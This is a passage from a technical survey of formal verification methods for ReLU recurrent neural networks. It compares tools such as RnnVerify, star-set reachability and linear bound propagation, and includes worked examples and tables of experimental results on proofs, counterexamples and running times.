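The smallest slope that works for h2 is 3. The bound for h1 must then allow for up to 3t from the second neuron and 3 from the input at every step, so its slope must be at least 3·T_max. A slope of 9 is enough for three steps and a slope of 30 for ten, but no fixed slope works for all t. RnnVerify's proofs therefore cover every length up to T_max. Their advantage over unrolling is that they need little more computation when T_max is large.

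Another weakness is that RnnVerify's bounds all pass through zero at t = 0, so none can be a nonzero constant. The neuron with the halved recurrent weight, h(t+1) = max(0, 0.5·h(t) + x(t)), never exceeds 6 if its inputs are at most 3, but the best available bound is 3t, which reaches 60 after 20 steps.

This weakness shows up in the experiments. Jacoby and colleagues trained six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each. Every network reads 40 numbers per step, has one or two recurrent layers with a few memory units followed by five ordinary layers of 32 neurons, and chooses among 20 speakers. They picked 25 random input points, repeated each one for 2 to 20 steps, and allowed every number to change by up to 0.01 at every step. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the resulting 2,850 queries (67 percent) and left the rest open. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 5,701 seconds.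 Marabou's checks of whether guesses were invariants took 85 percent of the total time. Queries with longer sequences were generally harder to prove, which Jacoby and colleagues attribute to bounds that keep growing while the neurons' values mostly don't.

They compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool from the previous section, on a seventh, smaller network. For a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, and RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours.

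### The dispute over RnnVerify's results

On this smaller network, Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 points, although RnnVerify had passed all 25. The two teams were asking different questions, so the results do not necessarily mean that one of the tools is wrong.

Both groups applied the same perturbations to the same 25 points, but they counted different things as failures. Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the speaker with the second-highest score could overtake the one with the highest, while Tran and colleagues checked whether any of the other 19 speakers could. Their counterexample, in which speaker 1 becomes speaker 10, contradicts RnnVerify only if speaker 10 had the second-highest score before the perturbation, and they don't say whether it did.

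RnnVerify also has some support on the narrower question, because RNSVerify, a complete method, gave the same answers on all the queries for the small network. But the same team prepared the queries for both tools, so an error in the preparation would have affected both.

Other evidence suggests a fault. For six of the 12 points, every star in the final output set contains counterexamples, and one of these points has 4,181 such stars. It would be odd if the runner-up, usually the closest rival, never won in any of them. The narrower question also hardly explains why RnnVerify still declared all 25 points robust when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change to 1. However, their runs of RnnVerify may not match the original ones, because they report 2,191 proofs on the six larger networks, 272 more than its developers did.

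Jacoby and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Running the network on the counterexamples and checking whether the runner-up gets the highest score in any of them would mostly settle the matter. Either way, a proof about the runner-up alone is weaker than a proof of local robustness as usually defined, and the 1,919 proofs should be read as proofs of this weaker property.

### Networks that forget

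Finite bounds that hold for sequences of any length exist when the effect of a network's past fades over time. A ReLU network is a contraction, and so has this property, if ρ, the largest factor by which its recurrent matrix W can stretch a vector, is less than 1. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so if two copies of the network start in different states and read the same inputs, each step multiplies the distance between their states by at most ρ.

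This gives an invariant without any search. If the input and bias together contribute at most M at each step, then

‖h(t+1)‖ ≤ ρ·‖h(t)‖ + M,

and the ball of radius M/(1 − ρ) is an invariant. For the neuron with the halved weight, ρ = 0.5 and M = 3, which gives the bound of 6.

Contraction also gives a form of robustness that holds for sequences of any length. If two input sequences never differ by more than ε at any step, the states they produce never differ by more than ‖U‖·ε/(1 − ρ), where ‖U‖ is the most that the input matrix can stretch a vector. With the halved weight and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.02. The label cannot change if the winning score on the original sequence leads by more than a state difference of that size could erase.

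Many tasks, however, require a network to remember earlier inputs, as the two-neuron network that tracks the largest number so far does. If one copy reads a 3 first and another reads a 2, and both then read only zeros, their outputs stay at 3 and 2 forever. The network therefore can't be a contraction under any measure of distance between states, and a contraction couldn't do this task. The network still has a bounded invariant, the triangle that the hybrid-automaton algorithm found in three steps.

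Control engineers have weaker conditions than contraction, written as linear matrix inequalities, which convex optimisation can verify without checking each activation pattern. In *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems*, La Bella, Farina and colleagues (2025) look for a Lyapunov function, a quadratic measure of the state's size that decreases at every step. If one exists for all states, the state returns to zero from any starting point. Their global condition can never hold for a control loop that contains a running total of past errors, a common element in controllers. They therefore add regional conditions, which produce an ellipsoid around the origin. A state that starts inside this ellipsoid stays there and returns to zero.

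These results are for smooth or clipped activations with values between −1 and 1, not for ReLU. The global condition requires only that a unit's output lie between zero and its input. This is also true of a ReLU, so the same argument should apply. The regional conditions depend on the upper limit of 1, which a ReLU doesn't have. Both kinds of condition concern a network's return to rest with no outside input. A network that keeps reading data needs a stronger property, such as incremental input-to-state stability, which limits the distance between two runs by the difference between their inputs. La Bella and colleagues cite published conditions for this property for several types of recurrent network.

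All such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails one may still be stable. Blondel, Tsitsiklis and colleagues proved in 2001 that stability is undecidable even for systems that only multiply the state by a matrix and clip the result.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Properties over unlimited time usually take one of two forms. "The pole always stays upright" has to hold at every step, and "the pendulum eventually reaches the top" has to hold at some step of every run. Linear temporal logic, a standard language in verification, builds more complicated statements out of these, such as "the agent eventually reaches the target and stays there". Some work uses the language only for sequences up to a fixed length. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, do this by propagating polyhedra. Hosseini and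 colleagues drop the limit on length, for agents with ReLU recurrent networks in environments with piecewise-linear rules. They prove that the general problem is undecidable, then combine three partial methods:

| Method | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Check finitely many steps | "eventually" | "always" |
| Find a loop | neither | "eventually" |
| Find an invariant | "always" | "eventually" |

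A run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal refutes the claim that the agent eventually reaches it, because the run can repeat the loop forever. Verifiers call such a run a lasso. The state must include the agent's memory as well as its surroundings.

The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print can report a loop where there is none. It computes the set of states the system can be in at each step without having reached the goal, and reports a loop as soon as the sets for two steps overlap. For example, a counter might start anywhere between 0 and 5 and go up by 1 at each step, with 100 as its goal. Its first two sets, 0 to 5 and 1 to 6, overlap, yet the counter never repeats a value and always reaches 100. The test is correct if there is a single starting state and the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, the mixed-integer program must require that a single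 run visit the same state twice. It can express this condition, but the printed algorithm omits it.

In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio gave the first sound algorithm for "always" properties of such agents, but reported no experiments. The algorithm tests whether the safe set is an invariant, so it fails whenever some safe state can lead to an unsafe one, even if that safe state never occurs.

The 2025 method searches from two directions. From below, it starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable in one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states are the smallest possible invariant. From above, it starts with all conceivable states and computes where they can be after each step. If all the states at step k are safe, every run is safe from step k onwards, and only the earlier steps remain to be checked.

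The two small networks from before show why both directions are useful. For the neuron with the halved weight, the search from below gives upper limits of 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.625, which keep growing towards 6, so the search never closes. The search from above starts with all states up to 100 and gives limits of 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9 and 8.9, so five steps prove that the state always stays below 10. For the network that tracks the largest number, the search from below closes after three steps, but the search from above never makes progress because a stored value of 100 stays at 100.

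Hosseini and colleagues tested "always" on agents that balance a pole on a cart, requiring that the pole's angle never exceed a limit ε and that the cart stay within 1 unit of the centre. They allowed up to nine search steps and 10,000 seconds.

| Agent's recurrent neurons | ε = π/40 (s) | ε = π/30 (s) | ε = π/20 (s) | ε = π/10 (s) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | all refuted |
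| 32 | 41.3 | over 10,000 | 7,571 | over 10,000 | proved at π/40 |
| 16 + 16 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 11.7 | all proved |

The last row is a success, with four proofs for unlimited time, found in seconds, for an agent with 32 recurrent neurons. Three came from above and one from below. As before, they apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

The row for the single layer of 32 neurons is puzzling. A pole that never exceeds π/40 never exceeds π/30, π/20 or π/10 either, so the 41-second proof settles all four columns. In that proof, the search from below closed after three steps. The set it found doesn't depend on ε, so the search should have closed just as quickly in the other columns. The long times therefore reflect the search or its implementation rather than the agent's safety. Hosseini and colleagues say only that this agent was more challenging.

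Checking "eventually" properties took longer. The task was to swing a pendulum to within a given distance of the top, with up to 20 search steps. For an agent with 20 recurrent neurons, the four queries took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. For an agent with two layers of 10, only one of the four queries finished, in 8,626 seconds, and the others timed out. Fast bound propagation alone settled none of the pendulum queries, so they all needed the mixed-integer solver. Because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain, the validity of any refutation also depends on whether the implementation checked for a genuine loop or only for overlapping sets.

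## What is gained and lost by over-approximating?

Exact methods are slow mainly because they treat the two pieces of every unstable ReLU as separate cases. An over-approximation covers both pieces with one larger set, so the analysis follows a single case, but some true properties become impossible to prove. In a recurrent network, this loss can grow with every time step because each step starts from the enlarged set from the previous step.

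### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l < 0 and u > 0. If we plot the output y against z, the ReLU runs along the horizontal axis from (l, 0) to the origin and then up the diagonal to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both pieces is the triangle with these three points as corners. Three inequalities describe it:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

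The triangle's upper edge, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), is also the upper bound on y in a mixed-integer solver's relaxation. The triangle has a base of length −l along the z-axis and a height of u, so its area is −l·u/2. The gap between the true output and the upper edge is largest at z = 0, where it is −l·u/(u − l). With bounds of −1 and 1, the area and the gap are both 0.5. With bounds of −0.01 and 1, the area is 0.005 and the gap is about 0.01, so relaxing a nearly stable neuron adds very little error.

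Relaxing a neuron adds one coefficient, for the neuron's output y, and three constraints to the star set without splitting it. One time step of a network with d neurons therefore adds at most d coefficients and 3d constraints, and the reachable set remains a single star however long the sequence is.

A neuron's triangle is the tightest convex set that describes that neuron alone, but combining the triangles of several neurons can give a looser set than necessary. Take two neurons that output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1. The first output minus the second is always x, but the triangles don't enforce this relation because each describes only one neuron. At x = 0 they allow the outputs (0.5, 0), although both true outputs are zero. Zhang and Xu warn that applying the triangle to every unstable neuron tends to make the sets far too large, so their method keeps the neurons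 with the largest triangles exact, up to a fixed number of binary variables.

### Linear bounds carried back through time

Even a single star becomes slow when each neuron's range requires solving a linear program. Linear bound propagation needs no solver. It keeps two straight lines for each neuron, one below the ReLU and one above it, and combines them by matrix multiplication. Ko and colleagues brought the technique to recurrent networks in 2019 with POPQORN, and Ryou and colleagues followed in 2021 with a polyhedral verifier that uses gradients to choose its bounds. Much of the work since concerns networks with gates, such as LSTMs, which multiply values together to control what is kept in memory. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, for example, Lin, Chen and colleagues use two planes to enclose the curved surface that such a product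 forms. A ReLU recurrent network has no such products, so lines are enough.

Lin and Hong use POPQORN's bounds as their starting point. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top of the triangle, and the lower line runs parallel to it through the origin:

λz ≤ y ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

The strip between the two lines has an area of −l·u, twice that of the triangle.

To prove that the correct label beats a rival, the method needs a lower bound on the difference g between their scores. This difference is a weighted sum of the final hidden state's entries, plus a constant. The method works backwards from the end of the sequence:

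1. It replaces each neuron's output by the lower line if the neuron's weight in g is positive, and by the upper line if the weight is negative. This can only make the expression smaller.
2. The expression now depends on the pre-activations of the last step. The method substitutes W h + U x + b for them, which leaves weights on the previous hidden state and on the last input.
3. It repeats both operations for each earlier step until it reaches h(0), which is known.

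The result is a linear lower bound on g in terms of the inputs, g ≥ k + p(0)·x(0) + … + p(T−1)·x(T−1). If each input number can differ from its original value by at most ε, the minimum of the right-hand side is its value on the original sequence minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of all entries of p(0), …, p(T−1). A positive minimum for every rival proves local robustness. The method computes the bounds l and u it needs by bounding the pre-activations of step 1, then step 2, and so on.

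The same procedure with the lines exchanged gives an upper bound on g. Because each neuron's two lines are parallel, the weights are the same in both passes, and the two bounds differ by exactly

Σ |a_i(t)| · (−l_i(t)·u_i(t)) / (u_i(t) − l_i(t)),

where the sum runs over all unstable neurons i at all steps t, and a_i(t) is the weight on neuron i's output when the backward pass reaches it. The formula shows how the sequence length enters. Every additional step adds terms to the sum. The weight on an early neuron has gone through the recurrent matrix W once for each later step, so it can grow quickly if W stretches vectors. And since the looseness of early steps also widens the ranges of later pre-activations, l and u move further apart as the sequence goes on.

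### How the error feeds back

The two-neuron network that identifies the smaller of two numbers shows the effect. Four exact stars gave a complete proof for this network. Let both inputs, x0 and x1, lie between −1 and 1. After the first step, the true state is (max(0, x0), max(0, −x0)). The first neuron's next pre-activation is x1 minus the state's first entry plus its second, which equals x1 − x0.

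Now relax both neurons at the first step. Their triangles allow the first entry to be as large as (x0 + 1)/2 and the second as large as (1 − x0)/2. If one entry takes its largest allowed value and the other its smallest, the next pre-activation is off by

(1 − |x0|)/2.

The error is zero at x0 = ±1 and reaches 1/2 at x0 = 0. With the parallel lines, the error can be 1/2 for every x0.

The pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2 with or without the relaxation. But the relaxed set loses part of the connection between the state and the inputs that produced it, and correctness on this task depends on that connection. If the analysis treats the second step exactly, the relaxed set contains a wrong answer for every pair with |x1 − x0| at most (1 − |x0|)/2. These pairs fill a quarter of the input square. With the parallel lines, the pairs with a wrong answer in the set fill about 44 percent. The network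 answers all of these pairs correctly, apart from ties, but the analysis can't show it.

One split on the sign of x0 removes the error. If x0 is positive, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, and if x0 is negative, the reverse holds. Both neurons are therefore stable in each case, and the next pre-activation is exactly x1 − x0. Checking whether the network can give the wrong answer when x0 ≥ x1 + 0.01 needs no further split, because x1 − x0 is at most −0.01 and both neurons are stable at the second step too. A star-set analysis therefore proves this half of the property with two cases.

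The error builds up over longer sequences. Suppose the same network keeps reading numbers between −1 and 1, and every step is relaxed. If all inputs are zero, the true state is always (0, 0), but the relaxed set allows the difference between the two entries to reach t − 1 + 2^(−t) after t steps. That is 0.5 after one step, 1.25 after two and about 3.06 after four. No input sequence can push the true difference beyond t, so after 20 steps the relaxed set for zero inputs allows almost every difference the network could have reached with any inputs. Removing the error entirely would require a split at each step, which could double the number of cases every time.

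This network is a bad case because the effect of past inputs never fades. In the neuron with the halved recurrent weight, the error stays bounded. With inputs between −3 and 3, the relaxed state can exceed the true state by 1.5 after one step, 2.25 after two and 2.625 after three, but always by less than 3, because each step halves the old error before adding new error. The looseness of a relaxation therefore depends on how long the network retains its past as well as on how many neurons are unstable, and relaxation works worst on tasks that require memory.

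### Relaxed star sets in practice

Tran and colleagues added the triangle to their star method, along with a setting called the relaxation factor. At 0 percent, the method solves linear programs to find the ranges of all unstable neurons. At 100 percent, it solves none and uses the rough ranges that serve as a first check in the exact method. At settings in between, it is meant to solve linear programs only for the neurons with the largest triangles.

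The score it uses for this, u(u − l)/2, is the area of a bigger triangle with corners (l, 0), (u, 0) and (u, u), not the area of the triangle itself. This can put neurons in the wrong order. A neuron with a range from −0.1 to 2 has a triangle of area 0.1 but a score of 2.1, while one with a range from −1 to 1 has a triangle of area 0.5 but a score of only 1. The program would start with the neuron where there is less to gain. The proofs remain valid because the rough ranges are valid, but a better score might have produced more proofs.

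Tran and colleagues tested the method on RnnVerify's six speaker-recognition networks, using the same 25 input points and perturbations. The table gives the number of points proved robust and the time taken, apparently the average per point. "4 + 4" means two recurrent layers with four memory units each.

| Memory units | 5 steps, linear programs | 5 steps, rough ranges | 20 steps, linear programs | 20 steps, rough ranges |
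|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 in 0.02 s | 23 in 0.01 s | 23 in 0.08 s | 23 in 0.05 s |
| 2 + 2 | 23 in 0.04 s | 21 in 0.01 s | 9 in 92 s | 6 in 0.28 s |
| 4 | 24 in 0.01 s | 23 in 0.01 s | 25 in 0.13 s | 24 in 0.05 s |
| 4 + 2 | 22 in 0.08 s | 16 in 0.02 s | 18 in 14 s | 15 in 0.33 s |
| 4 + 4 | 25 in 0.07 s | 22 in 0.02 s | 21 in 509 s | 12 in 0.43 s |
| 8 | 22 in 0.10 s | 13 in 0.01 s | 17 in 11 s | 9 in 0.07 s |

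The network with 4 + 4 units shows the tradeoff between precision and speed most clearly. At 20 steps, the linear programs prove that 21 of the 25 points are robust, taking 509 seconds for each, while the rough ranges prove 12 in less than half a second. The other four points may also be robust, but neither method can prove it.

Relaxation keeps the number of stars at one, but the time for this network still grows about 7,000-fold between 5 and 20 steps, while the input coefficients grow only from 200 to 800. Much of the remaining growth probably comes from neurons that the accumulated error has made unstable, since each one needs its own linear programs and makes all later programs larger. An intermediate relaxation setting can prove fewer cases and take longer. At 15 steps, the 4 + 4 network has 25 proofs at 70 seconds each with no relaxation, and 17 proofs at 114 seconds each with a relaxation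 factor of 50 percent. Looser ranges save some linear programs at first, but they leave more unstable neurons for the rest of the sequence.

Networks with the same number of memory units can differ in difficulty. For the network with one layer of four units, nearly all proofs still succeed at every length, and none takes more than about 0.14 seconds without relaxation. For the network with two layers of two units, the number of proofs falls from 23 to 9. A second recurrent layer may be harder because errors from the first layer feed back through its own recurrence and also enter the second layer's. With only six trained networks, the difference could also come from the particular weights.

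Of the 2,850 queries, with lengths from 2 to 20, Tran and colleagues proved 2,463 (86 percent) using linear programs for every unstable neuron and 1,978 (69 percent) using rough ranges alone. On the network with eight units, larger perturbations slowed every setting except the fully relaxed one, whose running time stayed the same because it solves no optimisation problems.

Choi and colleagues introduced sparse star sets for recurrent networks in *Reachability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) to limit the growth of the star itself. After a relaxed step, an unstable neuron's output is its new coefficient, and the older coefficients affect it only through the constraints. A sparse star omits the basis vectors that have become redundant and stores the constraint matrix in a compressed format that skips the zeros. In *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues describe an option to also remove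 coefficients according to how many layers ago they entered, which saves more memory but makes the set looser.

One experiment tested sparse stars on two gated networks, an LSTM and a GRU, that classify images of handwritten digits. Sparse stars proved the most cases when their ranges came from linear programs. A general library for linear bound propagation, auto_LiRPA, proved about as many when the perturbations were small but fewer as they grew, and POPQORN proved the fewest. The sequences had only two steps, so the experiment compares the quality of the approximations at a gate but gives little information about how accurate they remain over more steps.

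### Splitting only a few neurons

Lin and Hong's method is a compromise between relaxing every neuron and splitting every neuron. It first tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone. If that fails, it chooses an unstable neuron, splits its range at zero, and recomputes the bounds for both branches from that time step onwards. The split neuron is exact in each branch, and all the others remain relaxed. If the bounds prove the property in both branches, it holds for the original set of inputs. Otherwise the method splits again.

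In their illustration, the initial bounds show that the correct label scores at least 0.18 and its rival at most 0.21, which is not enough to certify the correct label. Two neurons are unstable, one at step 1 with a range from −0.04 to 0.09 and one at step 2 with a range from −0.02 to 0.05. Splitting the first neuron raises the correct label's lower bound to 0.23 in one branch and 0.27 in the other, and reduces the rival's upper bound to 0.19 and 0.17 respectively. Both branches pass, so the second neuron doesn't need to be split.

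The choice of which neurons to split matters because the number of branches can double with each split. Lin and Hong rank the unstable neurons by SHAP scores, which estimate how much each hidden value contributes to the winning label's score. These scores don't account for how much error a neuron creates. The area of the neuron's triangle measures that error, but not how much of it reaches the output. Lin and Hong split the five highest-scoring neurons in time order, so that an early split can tighten everything after it. The limit is 31 splits, the number in a full tree of depth five (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

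Lin and Hong trained networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 hidden neurons on two data sets. CIFAR10 consists of small colour photographs, which they cut into sequences of 8 to 32 pieces. The other data set records handwritten digits as pen strokes, in sequences of 30 to 45 steps. For each of the first 50 examples in each set, they raised the permitted perturbation ε from 0.005 towards 0.1 in increments of 0.001 until the plain bounds first failed, then tried refinement at that ε. They counted an example as "recovered" if refinement proved it robust there.

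A recovered example is therefore one for which refinement gained at least one increment of ε. The count doesn't show how much further the refined method could have gone, or at which ε the plain bounds failed, so an example that failed at 0.005 counts the same as one that failed at 0.09. The results for ReLU networks are given below as the number recovered out of the number that failed.

| Data | Steps | 16 neurons | 32 neurons | 64 neurons | 128 neurons |
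|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 32 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 15 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 13 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
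| Pen strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Refinement recovers more than half of the failures in the smallest, shortest setting and 8 percent in the CIFAR10 setting with 128 neurons and 32 steps. Lin and Hong think length matters most because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the error when the error has built up over more steps. Five candidates are 4 percent of the 128 neurons that a 16-neuron network evaluates over 8 steps, but about 0.1 percent of the 4,096 that a 128-neuron network evaluates over 32 steps.

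That arithmetic applies equally to width, yet on CIFAR10 at eight steps, making the network eight times wider hardly changes the result. Making the sequence four times longer at 128 neurons reduces the recoveries from 25 to 4. The difference comes from feedback, because errors from neurons in the same step only add up, whereas an error from an early step passes repeatedly through the recurrent weights and makes later neurons unstable. Width can still matter when the sequences are already long. On the pen strokes at 30 steps, going from 16 to 128 neurons hurts the result as much as the longest sequences do on CIFAR10.

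Part of the effect of length may come from the set-up. The limit ε applies to each step separately, so a photograph cut into 32 pieces is allowed to change twice as much overall, in Euclidean distance, as one cut into 8. Lin and Hong also trained a separate network for each length, and only one for each setting.

Refinement always took longer than the plain bounds. Lin and Hong also tried it on small LSTMs, where a split makes the approximation tighter but not exact, because the gates are curved. With 32 hidden units, refinement recovered 14 of 16 failures for one-step sequences and 8 of 50 for seven-step sequences.

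Refinement was easier for Zhang and colleagues in their study of the seven-neuron decision network. Their merged polyhedra were often precise enough that they needed few rounds of it, even though the sequences were longer. But they had trained their networks to be easy to verify, and the input at each step was two numbers instead of a slice of a photograph.

### What an "unknown" verdict means

A verdict of "unknown" doesn't show whether a violation is real or spurious. On the small speaker-recognition network, exact star sets found 12 of 25 points not robust at 20 steps, and the relaxed method of Tran and colleagues returned "unknown" for those points. It would also return "unknown" on the network that identifies the smaller number, for a property that holds for every input.

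When a linear program finds a violation in a relaxed star, it also finds values for the input coefficients, which define a complete input sequence. If the network violates the property when run on this sequence, the property is false. If it doesn't, the violation was spurious, but another sequence could still violate the property. Linear bounds also provide a candidate counterexample, the sequence in which every input moves as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the bound.

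The share of examples that a relaxed method proves robust is a lower limit on the share that is robust. For the network with 4 + 4 memory units at 20 steps, the rough ranges prove that at least 48 percent of the 25 points are robust, and the linear programs prove that at least 84 percent are. Comparing two networks by these shares can mislead, because the one with fewer proofs may be less robust or may only have more unstable neurons.

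More splits can turn an "unknown" into a proof of robustness, but Lin and Hong's procedure cannot return "not robust". If an example is not robust, the procedure keeps splitting until it reaches the limit, then returns "unknown". Proving that an example is not robust requires a counterexample or an exact method.

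## How fast does an exact answer become expensive?

The amount of computation needed for an exact answer depends mainly on how many cases the method has to follow. In theory, that number can be enormous even for a small network with a short input sequence. In experiments it has been far smaller, but for some inputs it still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Upper bounds on the number of sets

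A network with d neurons can go through at most 2^(dT) sequences of activation patterns in T steps. Tran and colleagues prove that their exact algorithm produces at most 2^(dT + p) star sets, where p is the number of output neurons that also apply a ReLU. The number of stars can grow exponentially, but each star stays fairly small because a time step adds only the constraints of one new input set and at most d constraints from splits.

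The bound 2^(dT) assumes that every neuron can be on or off at every step, independently of the others. A network that reads a single number per step has far fewer possible patterns. If it has no biases, every pre-activation at the first step is a multiple of x(0), so the sign of x(0) determines which neurons are on. Apart from the case x(0) = 0, sixteen neurons then have two possible patterns at that step instead of 65,536.

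The same idea gives a tighter bound for later steps. After t steps the network has read t numbers, which form a point in t-dimensional space. Within a region where all earlier activation patterns are fixed, each neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of those t numbers. The neuron switches where that function is zero, and the points where this happens lie on a hyperplane through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three).

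Let r(d, t) be the largest number of parts into which d such hyperplanes can cut the space. Suppose d − 1 of them are already in place, so there are at most r(d − 1, t) parts. They also cut the last hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer than the space, into at most r(d − 1, t − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces divides one existing part in two. Therefore

r(d, t) ≤ r(d − 1, t) + r(d − 1, t − 1), with r(1, t) = r(d, 1) = 2.

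Hyperplanes in general position reach this limit, which gives

r(d, t) = 2·[C(d−1, 0) + C(d−1, 1) + … + C(d−1, t−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For three lines through a point in the plane, the formula gives 2·(1 + 2) = 6 sectors.

Each region from the previous step is convex, so the new hyperplanes cut it into at most r(d, t) parts. The product of these limits over all steps is an upper bound on the number of regions. The table gives this bound for 16 neurons.

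| Step t | Parts per region, at most | Regions so far, at most | 2^(16t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 4.3 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 242 | 15,488 | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| 4 | 1,152 | 1.8 × 10^7 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 5 | 3,882 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 55,648 | 1.1 × 10^33 | 1.5 × 10^48 |

A 432-parameter network from ARC has sixteen neurons and runs for ten steps. For a network of this shape, the tighter bound is about 10^15 times smaller than the looser one, and nearly all of the reduction comes from the first few steps. By step 10 a region can split into 55,648 parts, close to the maximum of 65,536 for sixteen neurons at any step, and from step 16 onwards the two limits are the same.

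For any fixed number of steps, the bound is a polynomial in the hidden size d. It equals 4d for two steps, but for ten steps the polynomial has degree 45. If d is fixed instead, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

These figures apply to a network that has no biases and reads one number per step. Biases move the hyperplanes away from the origin, which allows more parts and raises the bound for ten steps to about 10^36. If the network reads q numbers per step, the space has qt dimensions after t steps. The tighter bound doesn't help for a network that reads 40 numbers per step and has at most 40 neurons, even at the first step.

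A network can have far fewer regions than the upper bound allows. The two-neuron network that picks the smaller of two numbers has only four regions, although the general bound is 16 and a tighter bound is 8. The bound assumes that the two neurons switch on different lines at the second step, but they switch on the same line. Trained weights can produce many such coincidences or near-coincidences, and a restricted set of inputs may also miss most of the regions. Because 10^33 is only an upper bound, an exact analysis of such a network may still be feasible.

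### How many sets an exact analysis produced

Tran and colleagues counted the star sets in their exact analysis of the small speaker-recognition network, which has one hidden layer. The table shows nine of their 25 input points.

| Input point | Sets, 5 steps | Sets, 10 steps | Sets, 15 steps | Sets, 20 steps | Time, 20 steps (s) | Robust at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 34 | 377 | 4,181 | 378 | no |
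| 21 | 2 | 26 | 288 | 3,194 | 162 | no |
| 10 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 22 | no |
| 22 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 | 20 | no |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 101 | 784 | 33 | no |
| 17 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 36 | 0.47 | yes |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 0.29 | yes |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | yes |

For the hardest point, number 24, the number of sets grows about 11-fold every five steps, or about 1.6-fold per step. Neither this paper nor that of Jacoby and colleagues, who trained the network, gives its hidden size, so we can't calculate the exact worst case. Even with a single hidden neuron, the number could double at every step, reaching 1,048,576 sets after 20 steps, about 250 times the number observed. Two neurons would allow about 10^12 sets.

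The running time for point 24 grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step, from 0.05 seconds at five steps to 1.2 at ten, 19 at fifteen and 378 at twenty. It grows faster than the number of sets because the time per set also increases, from roughly 0.02 to 0.09 seconds. This is probably because each star gains 40 coefficients per step and accumulates constraints. If the trends in set count and time per set continued, 30 steps would produce about half a million sets and take 40 hours, and 40 steps would produce 63 million sets and take well over a year.

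Most points are nothing like this. Twelve of the 25 have only one or two sets at all four lengths. At 20 steps, the median time is 0.18 seconds, but the mean is 25 seconds because five points take up 99 percent of the total time. Growth can also stop, as it does for point 8, which has 14 sets after both ten and twenty steps.

None of the five slow points were robust. Among the 13 points that the method proved robust at 20 steps, the hardest needed 36 sets and less than half a second. The long running times therefore came from finding every counterexample, not from proving robustness. For point 24, all 4,181 final sets contain counterexamples, so a program that stopped at the first counterexample could have shown that the point was not robust after examining a single final set. Slowness and fragility may be linked, because if a network amplifies small changes in its input, those changes are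 more likely both to switch neurons and to alter the label. But these results come from one small network with 25 input points, and a robust point could well be slow in another network.

RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, was about ten times slower on average than the star method at 20 steps, which would be roughly four minutes per point. The five slowest points dominate the star method's average, so we can infer little from the ratio about the easy ones. The two tools may also have been run on different queries, because it is unclear whether Tran's team gave RNSVerify the narrower query about the second-placed speaker.

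The running time of mixed-integer methods can also grow much more slowly than in the worst case. With 64 recurrent neurons, the number of activation patterns can grow by a factor of 2^64 per step. In the spacecraft experiment, which used a network of that size, the running time of Hosseini and Lomuscio's encoding grew by an average factor of between 1.8 and 1.9 per step from one to ten steps. RNSVerify's running time grew more than fourfold per step over the first five steps.

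### What decides the rate of growth

An exact method branches only at unstable neurons. If N counts each neuron once for every step at which it is unstable, the method produces at most 2^N sets. Zhang and Xu, whose method uses one binary variable for each unstable neuron at each step, note that N depends on the sizes of the starting set and the network, and on the number of steps. N also depends on the weights, because they determine whether differences between states shrink or grow.

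A network with one neuron is enough to see how these factors interact. Let

h(t+1) = max(0, x(t) + w·h(t)),

with h(0) = 0 and a negative recurrent weight w, so that a large state pushes the next one down. The following table gives the exact number of sets for two weights and two ranges of inputs, both centred on 2.

| Weight w | Inputs | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
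| −0.5 | 1.95 to 2.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 to 3 | 8 | 89 | 987 | 10,946 |
| −1 | 1.95 to 2.05 | 4 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
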